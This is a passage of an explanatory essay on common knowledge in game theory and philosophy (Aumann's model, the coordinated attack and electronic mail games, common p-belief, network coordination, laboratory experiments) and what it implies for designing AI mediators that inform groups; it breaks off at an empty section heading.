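# Designing AI mediators that produce common knowledge rather than private beliefs

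## What common knowledge adds to accurate beliefs

In game theory and philosophy, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge helps explain how people act together when nobody wants to act alone, whether they are keeping an appointment or going on strike. It has become a practical concern for AI systems, which answer people's questions in private, rank what people read about one another and draft statements for whole groups. A system that does any of this well may still leave every user accurately informed about an issue but unsure what the other users know.

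*Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) describes a classroom game, taken from the philosopher Daniel Greco, in which accurate beliefs are not enough for people to coordinate. A professor asks each student to write down the name of a US state without communicating. If they all write the same name, and it is not the state they are in, each student gets $10. Otherwise nobody gets anything. In the first version, the professor tells the whole class beforehand that she grew up in Maine, and the students will probably all write Maine. In the second, she whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student has the same true information about her childhood as in the first version, but nobody has much reason to write Maine, because each student thinks the others haven't been told. The prize most likely goes unclaimed.

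### Levels of knowledge

After the whispers, the students have a shared belief, which is a belief that everyone in the group holds, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. (Game theorists call a fact that everyone knows "mutual knowledge.") The students lack accurate second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. The term "higher-order belief" covers second-order beliefs and every level above them.

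Better second-order beliefs would not be enough. In another of Greco's versions, the professor whispers to each student that she has told everyone about Maine, but that only this student knows she has done so. Each student then knows that the whole class knows about Maine, but believes that every classmate thinks no one else does. A student who believes this has little reason to expect the others to write Maine.

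The spoken version is a public event, meaning that everyone observes it and sees the others observing it. Such an event can change behaviour even when everyone already knows its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells a puzzle about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces, who can each see every face but their own. Suppose that exactly two, Cathy and Mark, are messy. Every diner sees at least one messy face, so everyone knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that somebody is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves, and at the second Cathy and Mark both reach for a napkin.

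Before the announcement, Cathy thought her own face might be clean. If it were, Mark would see only clean faces and would not know that anyone was messy. After the announcement, if Mark had seen only clean faces, he would have known his own was messy and wiped it at the first ring. He didn't, so Cathy infers that he sees a messy face, which must be hers. Mark infers in the same way that his own face is messy.

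### Aumann's model

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) formalized these ideas. The model has a set of possible states of the world, and an event is a set of these states. Each person has an information partition, which sorts the states into cells. A person can tell two states apart only if they lie in different cells, and she knows an event when every state in her current cell belongs to it.

Rosa and Tom have a joint project that is good with probability one half. If it is good, an adviser posts each of them a letter saying so, and each letter arrives with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If it is bad, the adviser sends nothing. There are five possible states: the project is bad, or it is good and both letters arrive, only Rosa's arrives, only Tom's arrives, or neither arrives.

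| State | Project | Letters that arrive | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | bad | none | 0.500 |
| n | good | none | 0.245 |
| r | good | Rosa's only | 0.105 |
| t | good | Tom's only | 0.105 |
| rt | good | both | 0.045 |

Rosa can tell only whether her own letter has arrived, so her cells are {r, rt} and {b, n, t}. Tom's are {t, rt} and {b, n, r}. Let E be the event that the project is good, {n, r, t, rt}. Suppose both letters arrive. Rosa's cell {r, rt} lies inside E, so she knows E, and Tom knows E for the same reason.

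Let K(E) be the event that everyone knows E, which is the set of states in which each person's cell lies inside E. Here K(E) is {rt}. K(K(E)), the event that everyone knows that everyone knows E, is empty because Rosa's cell at rt also contains r, where Tom has no letter. An event E is common knowledge in a state if the state belongs to K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and every further term. Since K(K(E)) is empty, E is not common knowledge between Rosa and Tom in any state.

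Aumann also supplied a test that avoids the endless list. A state is reachable if a chain of links connects it to the true state, where each link joins two states that one of the people cannot tell apart. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every reachable state. In rt, Rosa cannot rule out r, and in r, Tom could not rule out b, so b, the state where the project is bad, is reachable in two links. Rosa and Tom have both ruled out a bad project, but Rosa thinks Tom may not have, so it is not common knowledge that the project is good.

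If the adviser instead tells them together in one room, that state is alone in its cell in both partitions. No other state is reachable from it, so the project's quality immediately becomes common knowledge.

### How one event can settle every level

One objection to common knowledge is that no human mind could satisfy its endless list of conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the separate propositions in the first four levels alone: 30 for two people, 340 for four, and over 11,000 for ten. Lederman finds this objection weaker than it looks, because people hold endless sets of beliefs without effort. For example, Lederman believes, for every number above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. The simpler belief that nobody has seen him at all plausibly explains the whole set.

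The philosopher David Lewis proposed a basis of this sort for common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). A state of affairs can serve as the basis if everyone has reason to believe that it holds, if it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and if it indicates to everyone the fact in question. Lewis also assumed that people know they share standards of reasoning and relevant information, so each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions.

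Suppose the adviser speaks to Rosa and Tom in one room. Rosa has reason to believe that the announcement took place, and it indicates to her both that the project is good and that Tom heard the announcement. Since she assumes Tom reasons as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe the project is good. Tom can reason the same way about her, and she can see that he can, which gives the next level, and so on. Neither of them has to work through these levels, because Lewis's levels, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consist of reasons to believe, which a person may have without ever forming the belief. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", since a basis of this kind can mislead everyone together.

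The common knowledge that a public event creates depends on what the people observing it already commonly believe. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, imagines two Californians in a room when the lights go out. It immediately becomes common belief between them that the power has failed. It becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped only if they already commonly believed that clocks stop when the lights go out. People often lack such shared background beliefs when they hear public statements on divisive subjects. Two factions may watch the same official announcement, each aware that the other is watching, but if one thinks the source is dishonest, the only thing that becomes common knowledge is that the announcement was made.

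Aumann's partition model does not represent this step separately, because it assumes that people know how others receive information. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that Lewis's theory differs from later game theory on this point because it analyses how people reason from the basis to their conclusions. Lewis's version is more useful for designing messages because it gives conditions that a particular message can meet or fail.

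### A joining game

Rosa and Tom must now decide separately whether to join the project. If it is good and both join, each gets a payoff of 10. Someone who joins alone gets 0, as does anyone who joins a bad project. Someone who stays out gets 6 whatever the other person does.

| | Tom joins | Tom stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa joins** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Rosa stays out** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

This is a coordination game because each person's best action depends on what the other does, and both gain if their actions fit together. If Rosa thinks Tom will join with probability *p*, joining a good project is worth 10*p* to her on average. Staying out is worth 6, so she needs *p* to be at least 0.6 to join.

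Suppose again that both letters have arrived. Rosa is certain that the project is good, but she gives only a 0.3 probability (0.045 divided by 0.150) to Tom having a letter. She knows that without one he would stay out, because he would put the chance of a good project at about 0.41 and joining could bring him at most 4.1. The probability that he joins is therefore at most 0.3, which makes joining worth at most 3 to Rosa, so she stays out. Tom reasons the same way about her and also stays out. Each gets 6 when they could have had 10, even though neither made a mistake or held a false belief.

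More evidence about the project cannot help Rosa and Tom, since both are already certain about it. Suppose instead that a friend privately shows Rosa that Tom's letter has arrived and privately shows Tom that Rosa's has, and that each thinks the friend visited no one else. Each now knows that the other knows. But Rosa still thinks Tom puts only a 0.3 probability on her knowing, so she expects him to stay out and stays out too. She no longer doubts that Tom knows, but doubting that he knows she knows has the same effect.

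An announcement made to both people together leaves no doubt about whether each knows it, whether each knows that the other knows it, and so on. A weaker condition, such as common *p*-belief, can also support joining. Common *p*-belief replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*" at every level, and it can be sufficient when *p* is high enough.

Even common knowledge that the project is good does not guarantee that anyone joins. If Rosa expects Tom to stay out, her best choice is still to stay out, and the same holds for him. Lewis noticed this in Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. Staying with the hunt can become a convention among them, but so can splitting up to chase rabbits, which *Convention* calls a poorer equilibrium. The 0.6 threshold applies to the probability that the other person will join. Publicizing the project's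 merits therefore removes one obstacle, but publicizing people's readiness to join bears more directly on the decision. A declaration of readiness is also believable in this game, because someone who means to stay out gets 6 regardless and gains nothing by persuading the other to join.

Lederman doubts that the classroom examples prove a general need for common knowledge. Readers may feel that the whispering fails because the whispers are strange and hard to follow, and perhaps some fixed number of levels, say four, would work as well as the whole series. These objections apply less to the joining game, because its result comes from arithmetic and the first two levels are enough to show the problem. The game doesn't show how many levels real people need.

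### Common ground and pluralistic ignorance

Writers on language use a related term, common ground, for what participants in a conversation take to be jointly accepted for its purposes. In the simplest conversations, according to Stalnaker, this is just their common belief. But people can also accept something without believing it, as a temporary assumption or as a pretence that they all recognise. If a stranger asks a man holding his baby daughter how old "he" is, and the man answers without correcting the mistake, it is common ground for the rest of the chat that the baby is a boy, even though her father doesn't believe it. It can't be common knowledge, because nobody can know something false. When an AI mediator drafts a text for a group to adopt, the members may likewise accept the wording as a basis for going on together without all believing it, and a reader who then takes the text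 as a record of their convictions will be wrong about some of them.

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground. A speaker presents something, and the listener shows they have understood, with a nod or an "uh-huh", until both take it as established well enough for current purposes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that broadcasters and newspapers lack this feedback and have to guess what their audiences share.

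In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) simulated how missing feedback might affect common ground across a network. Each simulated agent has a degree of certainty that others know each of several competing items, such as rival slang words. At every step, one agent presents an item to a neighbour, whose response may not reach the sender. When senders took silence as acceptance and had many items to choose from, common ground collapsed. When responses seldom got through and senders took silence as rejection, the whole population settled on a single common ground. The simulations involved no human subjects, so they are a reason to investigate how a platform's users interpret silence, but they don't measure its effect on any real platform.

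Silence also sustains pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view while wrongly thinking that most others do not. Suppose that 80 of 100 employees want to abolish a weekly meeting, but each of the 80 guesses that only about 30 colleagues agree. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as support for the meeting. Unlike Rosa and Tom, who were only uncertain about each other, these employees are mistaken. An anonymous poll would correct the mistake, but if the company sent the result to each employee in a private message, they could still doubt that their colleagues had seen it or believed it. Reading the result aloud at the meeting would correct the mistake and also remove much of that doubt.

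### Disagreement that everyone knows about

Common knowledge doesn't require agreement. When a committee splits seven to five in a show of hands, the count and each member's vote become common knowledge. Members can then stop arguing for a proposal that has no chance of passing and work on one that both sides have openly accepted.

A theorem of Aumann's seems at first to rule out disagreement that is common knowledge. If two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. To prove this, we divide the set of all reachable states into cells of the first person's partition. Because her probability is common knowledge, it is the same in every cell, so it is also the event's probability across the whole set. The same argument applies to the second person. Both numbers are therefore the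 probability of the same event, in the same set of states, under the same prior, so they must be equal.

Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example of four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, and the second only whether it is in {α, β, γ} or is δ. If the true state is α, the first person assigns the event {α, δ} a probability of 1/2 and the second assigns it 1/3. Each knows the other's figure. But the second person cannot rule out γ, and in γ the first would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore does not know that the first knows the second's figure, so the two figures are not common knowledge.

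The two people now announce their estimates. The second person goes first and says "one third", which publicly rules out δ. If the state were γ, the first person could now work that out and would answer "zero". The first person instead answers "one half", which rules out γ, so the second person moves to 1/2 as well. Each announced a number that the other already knew, yet the announcements still changed the second person's estimate.

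Opinions about matters of fact may therefore shift once people exchange them openly. Much disagreement will remain, because Aumann's theorem assumes that people share the same priors and trust each other's reasoning. Aumann remarked that people who respect one another do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. The theorem also doesn't cover people who agree about the facts but want different things, as members of a divided committee often do.

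### AI mediators

An AI mediator is an AI system that selects, writes or passes on what people learn about an issue and about one another. In many such systems, each participant communicates only with the mediator, an arrangement human mediators call caucus mediation. A private message can give Rosa excellent reason to believe what it says about the project, but no reason to think Tom has received it, unless its wording or her knowledge of the system indicates that he has. Private messages could in principle still create common knowledge, as an announcement to both of them in the same room would, if they stated that Rosa and Tom were receiving the same words. Each would have to trust the message and expect the other to read and trust it too.

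We should consider separately what a participant learns from each of four kinds of mediator, both about the issue and about the other participants. Personal assistants are chatbots that people consult individually. Someone can learn a great deal about an issue from one without learning what other people have learned from theirs. Rankers decide which posts or notes people see and in what order. Some use bridging, which favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other, rather than content with the most approval or engagement. A reader who knows this rule can treat an item's appearance as evidence about other people's views. Statement writers collect a group's opinions and draft a text for its members to endorse. Opinion maps come from platforms where large numbers of people vote on short statements, and they show where clusters of voters agree and where they divide. A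 participant can see other people's opinions on such a map but may still not know how many of those people have looked at it.

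## How close to common knowledge a group must come

Rosa and Tom could settle everything by listening to the adviser together in one room. People who use an AI mediator are rarely in the same room, so they depend on messages that can get lost, arrive late or go unread. No exchange of such messages can give them exact common knowledge, but they can still act together on something weaker. How much weaker it can be depends on how much a person loses by acting alone, how large the group is and how many members must take part.

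### The coordinated attack problem

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, retell a story from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals have camped with their divisions on the hills above a valley that an enemy holds. They will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

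General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, so A now knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and expects A to hold back if it did not. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and its sender does not know whether it arrived.

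To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some number could guarantee a joint attack, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. The number cannot be zero either, because B would then know of no plan. Halpern and Moses show more generally that communication cannot produce common knowledge where delivery is not guaranteed.

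Guaranteed delivery does not by itself create common knowledge if the delay is uncertain. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe a case in which every message arrives, either at once or after a short delay, but the generals' clocks are not synchronized. Suppose the delay is one second. One second after sending the message, A knows that B has it. B thinks it may have arrived instantly, so B must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that A knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the message never becomes common knowledge. A notification that reaches every phone within a minute has the same defect, unless it shows when it was sent and the phones share a clock, in which case everyone can wait for the minute to pass.

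The generals fail because they insist on a guarantee. Morris and Shin point out that one message does nearly as well as perfect communication if the generals follow orders fixed in advance, as computers on a network do. General A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, General B attacks on receiving the message, and the plan fails only when the message gets lost. People usually decide for themselves after seeing which messages have arrived, which makes coordination much harder.

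### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much harder in 1989. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, gives a version with convenient numbers. Two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B. A fair coin decides whether they are playing game *a* or game *b*. In both games A pays 0 whatever the other player does. In game *a*, anyone who chooses B loses 2. In game *b*, B is worth choosing if the other player also chooses it:

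| Game *b* | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only Row learns which game it is. If it is game *b*, Row's computer sends a message to Column's, and each computer automatically replies to every message it receives. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

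In game *b*, a player who thinks the other will choose B with probability *q* expects *q* − 2(1 − *q*) from choosing it too. That is positive only if *q* is above two thirds. Assuming that both players are rational, and that this is common knowledge, we can work out their choices one message at a time:

1. If Row has sent nothing, it is game *a*, and Row plays A.
2. If Column has sent nothing, either it is game *a* (prior probability 0.5) or Row's first message got lost (0.05). Column therefore gives game *a* a probability of 10/11. Choosing B would bring Column −19/11 at best, so Column plays A.
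3. If Row has sent one message, either that message got lost (0.05) or Column's reply did (0.045). Row gives 10/19 to the possibility that Column received nothing and will play A. The chance that Column plays B is at most 9/19, or 0.47, so Row plays A.
4. If Column has sent one message, either it got lost or Row's answer to it did. The odds are the same as in step 3. If Column's message got lost, Row has sent only one message and will play A, so Column plays A as well.

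The same reasoning applies to two or more messages, so neither player ever chooses B. After a long exchange, each knows that it is game *b*, knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels. But each also knows that either their own last message or the reply to it was lost. The reply could be lost only if the player's own message had arrived, so the player's own message is always slightly more likely to be the missing one. This is true even if only one message in a million gets lost, so a more reliable network does not help. By the same reasoning, nobody would join in the joining game, because its threshold of 0.6 is also above one half.

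Coordination becomes possible if Row's computer sends one message and Column's sends no automatic reply. In game *b*, Row thinks with probability 0.9 that the message has arrived, which is well above two thirds. Column, on receiving it, knows that the game is *b* and that Row has this level of confidence. Both can sensibly play B, and they will succeed nine times in ten. Morris and Shin make the same comparison for the generals. With automatic replies, a missing reply gives the sender a reason to hold back, and the recipient, fearing this, has a reason to hold back too.

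### Common *p*-belief

The number of levels of knowledge is therefore a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better one in 1989. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has occurred. A fact is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has occurred and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least *p* whenever that event occurs. They proved that this definition is equivalent to the level-by-level one, so we can check one event instead of every level.

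Suppose an event F occurs only if Rosa and Tom's project is good, and whenever F occurs, each of them gives it a probability of at least 0.6. Suppose also that each plans to join if they give F at least that probability. Both will then join whenever F occurs. So when Rosa gives F a probability of at least 0.6, she gives at least that much to the project being good and Tom joining. Joining is then worth at least 6 to her, and staying out would get her 6. The same is true of Tom, so each has reason to follow the plan if the other does.

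In the original story, F is the event that both letters arrive. Each letter arrived with probability 0.3, so F was only 0.3-evident and the recipients stayed out. If each letter arrived with probability 0.95, joining would be worth 9.5 to anyone who received one, even without confirmation.

It matters that F guarantees a good project. If F made Rosa and Tom each only 0.6 confident that the project was good, Rosa might assign probability 0.4 to the project being bad and another 0.4 to F not having occurred, leaving as little as 0.2 for a good project that Tom joins. Common 0.8-belief that the project is good would always be enough, because a doubt of 0.2 about the project and another 0.2 about F would still leave at least 0.6.

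In the electronic mail game, it is never common ½-belief that the players are in game *b*, however many messages get through. The possible outcomes can be ordered by the number of messages sent, and any event that rules out game *a* has an earliest outcome in this order. One of the players cannot tell that outcome from the one just before it, which lies outside the event, and gives the preceding outcome a probability of at least 10/19. That player therefore gives the event a probability of at most 9/19. By contrast, a single unconfirmed message gives the players common 0.9-belief that they are in game *b*.

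The result also depends on the confidence threshold being above one half. If a player who chose B alone lost 0.8 instead of 2, the threshold would be only 0.44. When Row has sent only one message, it puts the probability that the message arrived at 0.47, which is enough. Both players could then choose B whenever the first message got through, regardless of how many replies arrived.

Morris and Shin report a general result of this kind, due to Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, for people who start from the same prior probabilities. If an event has probability 1 − δ and *p* is below one half, then the event is common *p*-belief between two people with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*). For example, an event with probability 0.95 is common 0.4-belief with probability at least 0.85, whatever messages the two people exchange. The guarantee disappears as *p* approaches one half. Reducing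 the loss from acting alone can therefore partly substitute for better communication. If someone who joined a good project alone got 4 instead of 0, the threshold in the joining game would fall from 0.6 to one third.

Common *p*-belief is less useful when people must choose a point on a scale. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They would like to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, but they care most about being close together. The general who lives in town sees the weather. The visitor has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε.

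Each general's best choice is the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. The distance between each general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots must therefore be 1 − 2ε times the distance between the other's, where ε is the probability that the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is wrong 5 per cent of the time, each distance must be 0.9 times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. The generals have to meet at the same place in all weathers, even though it is common 0.95-belief what the weather is. A group choosing between joining and staying out can tolerate some doubt, but a group that must match an exact figure or date to changing circumstances may not be able to.

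### The size of the group

In a version of the joining game with *n* people, someone who joins a good project gets 10 if all the others join and 0 if any of them stays out. Someone who stays out still gets 6. When the project is good, the adviser sends a broadcast that reaches each person independently with probability 0.95. Anyone it misses will think the project is probably bad and stay out.

In a group of *n* people, a recipient's confidence that the broadcast reached all the others is 0.95 to the power *n* − 1. For ten people that is 0.63, which is high enough for them to join. Adding an eleventh who knows as much as everyone else lowers it to 0.599, just below the threshold, so nobody joins.

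| Probability of reaching each person | Largest group that can act if all must join |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 511 |

A group ten times as large needs about a tenth of the failure rate. No ordinary channel could meet this standard for a city, since some residents will always miss the message.

The calculation is very different if the project needs only 80 per cent of the group. In a group of 1,000, the broadcast reaches about 950 people, give or take about 7, and has a negligible chance of reaching fewer than 800. In a group of ten, a recipient can be 99 per cent sure that it has reached at least seven of the other nine. A larger group is now safer, because the share of people reached varies less. However, the quota must be below the share who will act, not just the share who receive the message. If one recipient in five distrusts the broadcast and ignores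 it, only about 760 of the 1,000 will join. The project will then almost certainly fall short of the 800 it needs, so people who do trust the broadcast should stay out too.

The figures also assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that one server sends the broadcast, which reaches everyone 95 per cent of the time and nobody the other 5 per cent. Each person's chance of receiving it is still 0.95, but anyone who receives it can be certain that all the others have too. A group of any size could then act, even if everyone had to join. To judge whether a message can coordinate a group, we need to know how likely the others are to have received it when one person has, and we can't work that out from the delivery rate alone.

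### Networks of contacts

*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) models people who tell their contacts in a network whether they are willing to take part in a collective action. Each person has a threshold, the total number of participants needed to make taking part worthwhile.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee are all willing to act, but each will do so only if sure that at least three of the four will act. Each exchanges messages only with their two neighbours in a ring. Ann hears from Ben and Dee, so she knows of three willing people, including herself. But Ben hears only from Ann and Cal. If Cal were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people and would hold back. Ann has not heard from Cal, so she cannot rule this out and holds back as well. The others reason in the same way, so nobody acts, although each knows that enough people are willing.

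If Ann, Ben and Cal all talk to one another instead, they will act, even though this takes three connections and the ring took four. Each knows that the other two are willing and have heard the same things. A group in which everyone is connected to everyone else is called a clique. Now suppose that Dee's threshold is four. She needs to hear from all three members of the clique, but they do not need to hear from her, since they will act anyway.

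Chwe proves that the smallest networks that make coordination possible are all what De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, calls hierarchies of cliques. Initial adopters have common knowledge among themselves, followers learn about the initial adopters and have common knowledge among themselves, and so on down to the late adopters. Common knowledge across the whole population is therefore unnecessary, as long as a group with low thresholds has it and others can see that group. Coordination also depends on where the people most disposed to act are in the network. Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, found that spreading them through a network can help collective action but spreading them too thinly can hurt it.

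The shape of a network can affect whether people coordinate, even when everyone learns the truth. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies people who want to coordinate with their immediate neighbours, but only if conditions are favourable. Each person receives a private signal about the conditions and also learns the signals of everyone within a certain distance. As that distance grows, everyone learns whether conditions are favourable. Neighbours can then coordinate on a two-dimensional grid, but on a line everyone still chooses the safe option.

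Two neighbours on a line see the same signals except for one at each end. Someone with marginal evidence must therefore expect a neighbour's evidence to be marginal too, and doubt spreads along the line. Rospuskova and colleagues describe this as a spatial version of the electronic mail game, with distance along the line replacing the number of messages. But neighbours on a grid each see many signals that the other does not. In favourable conditions most of these will be encouraging, so a person with marginal evidence can expect a neighbour to be convinced.

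### Whether people have common knowledge at all

Some philosophers think these puzzles show a fault in the theory rather than a difficulty for real people. Lederman thinks it is plainly reasonable to attack after a few messages, and imagines generals who held back explaining to their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack." People who play similar games in laboratories often do choose the risky option after a few messages.

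Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Suppose Column has sent one message and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Row is impulsive and plays B after sending just one. Otherwise Row is cautious and waits until sending a second. The chance that Row has sent a second message is 9/19, so Column expects Row to play B with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or 0.79. That is above two thirds, so a perfectly rational Column will play B. A still more cautious player who thinks the other might be like Column can reasonably play B after a few more messages, and so on. Nobody needs to be impulsive, as long as people suspect that others might be, or suspect that others suspect it.

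This convincingly explains why confirmations often work in ordinary life, but it also implies that their success depends on what people expect of each other's habits. Friends who have arranged many dinners by text know that one "see you there" is enough, while strangers from opposed political camps have no such experience.

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge of anything. In his example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, stand in full view of each other on a game show and look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm. If only one presses, or the mast is not taller than 100 cm, whoever pressed pays $100. It seems completely public that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

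But eyesight is inexact. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it does, then for all Columba knows it looks 298 cm tall to Roman. After 200 such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so the two do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. This is true even if they both know their own minds perfectly, as long as each is slightly unsure how tall the mast looks to the other.

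Lewis's account of common knowledge may survive the sailboat case. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that people in this case lack the endless levels of knowledge, but argue that they can still have endless levels of reasons to believe. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 299 cm tall, but that gives him no reason to believe that it is. Every step in the chain is a possibility of this kind, and the chain never gives either of them a reason to think the other lacks a reason to believe the mast is tall enough. The philosopher Richmond Thomason, who also defends the idea of shared attitudes, treats Lederman's objections as a form of scepticism that calls for a philosophical answer rather than a technical one.

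The payoffs may explain why nobody would hesitate in practice. With $1,000 to win and $100 to lose, a player needs only a one in eleven chance that the mast is tall enough and the other will press. Consider the event that the mast looks so tall to both players that no error of eyesight could mean it is too short. If errors are equally likely in either direction and the mast could have been any height, even a player to whom it only just looks that tall gives about even odds that it looks at least that tall to the other, which is far more than one in eleven. If the fine were much larger than the prize, a borderline case would be a problem, although a mast of 300 cm would still seem an easy case to most people. Designers can reasonably aim for the probabilistic standard and leave open whether anyone ever meets the exact one. *Community by Design* (2025), a paper on social media, explicitly takes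 this approach and calls literal common knowledge "an absurdly stringent condition."

Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Worlds and Shared Minds*, propose that when something is public, people rely on collective attention, the experience that "we" are attending to it. Someone watching a storm with a friend thinks "we are watching the storm" and need not consider what the friend knows about what she knows. That single thought involves no separate point of view that might lack the information. Collective attention arises most readily when people receive information publicly and at the same time.

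Collective attention explains how people can feel sure enough to act without reasoning through the levels, but they can be mistaken, since one person may feel that "we" saw a message that the other never opened. Shteynberg and colleagues also report that people do not seem to enter a state of collective attention readily with those who are socially distant from them. Members of opposed groups who receive the same message from an AI mediator may therefore need explicit evidence that the other side has seen it, whereas friends would take that for granted.

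## How people act on public and private information

Fully rational players of the electronic mail game never take the risky action, however many private messages get through. But in laboratory games, many real people take the risk after one or two private messages, though more do so after a public announcement. Field experiments have had mixed results. In Saudi Arabia, a private message about other men's opinions was enough to change what husbands and wives did.

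### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, gave people a choice between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner chose the same. There were four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the story, a baker can make dinner rolls for a small profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns pay only if the butcher makes hot dogs, which is worth the butcher's while only when hot dogs fetch a high price. Today the price is high, and the two may know this in four ways:

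1. A messenger tells the baker, who doesn't know whether the butcher has heard.
2. The baker also learns that the butcher has heard, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker has.
3. The butcher knows that the baker has heard, and the baker knows this. But the butcher doesn't know that the baker knows anything about what the butcher has heard.
4. A loudspeaker announces the price to both.

A strict reasoner would bake buns only in the fourth case, by the same argument that kept Rosa and Tom out of their project.

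Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave rough results to the Harvard Gazette for *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). In 2019, Peters and colleagues repeated the experiment with 247 participants, after excluding another 345. FORRT, an open-science group, lists the repeat as successful in its catalogue of replications, under the entry *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*.

| What the participant knew | Chose to work together, original | Chose to work together, replication |
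|---|---|---|
| 1. The price | about 15% | 39% |
| 2. That the partner knew it too | about 50% | 43% |
| 3. That the partner knew the participant knew | about 50% | 55% |
| 4. The price, from a loudspeaker | about 85% | 70% |

The loudspeaker did best in both versions, but the gap between the first row and the last was about 70 percentage points in the original and 31 in the replication. The original results fit Thomas and colleagues' conclusion that people treat common knowledge as a category of its own, because a third level of knowledge added little to the second and the loudspeaker added a lot. In the replication, the share rose at every step, which would also happen if people grew more confident as their knowledge deepened, as common *p*-belief would suggest. The replication had only about 60 people in each group, too few to tell which account is right.

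Even the smaller gap could change whether joining is worthwhile. Suppose people joined Rosa and Tom's project at the replication's rates. If the other person joins 55 per cent of the time, joining is worth 5.5 on average, less than the 6 from staying out. If the other person joins 70 per cent of the time, joining is worth 7. But two people who each join independently 70 per cent of the time will both join only 49 per cent of the time, so about half of the pairs would still not join together after a public announcement.

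Private messages did better in another game. In *You better play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) had pairs of players each pick a number from 1 to 7, with new partners drawn at random over thirteen rounds. A player's payoff was 6 plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the amount by which the player's own number exceeded the lower one. If both players chose 7, each got 13, and if both chose 1, each got 7. A player who chose 7 when the partner chose 1 got only 1. Going one number higher gains a point if the partner goes at least that high and loses a point otherwise, so it raises the expected payoff when the chance that the partner will do so is above one half.

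After some practice rounds, the players received outside advice to choose 7. The experimenters varied what each player knew about whether the other had received it. The advice raised the share choosing 7 in every version, even when neither player knew that the other had it. Under some conditions, pairs coordinated more often when each player knew that the other had the advice than when the advice was common knowledge, the opposite of what Devetag and colleagues had predicted.

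The two games may have differed because of what the messages were about. The baker's message was news that working together could be worthwhile, so a butcher who missed it had no reason to try. Devetag's players already knew the payoffs and could see that 7 was best for both, but each needed a reason to think the other would try for it. A hint pointing to the obvious choice may have given them that reason without anyone working out who else had read it. This doesn't explain why common knowledge sometimes did worse, and one experiment is weak evidence that it generally would.

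### What people infer from a public event

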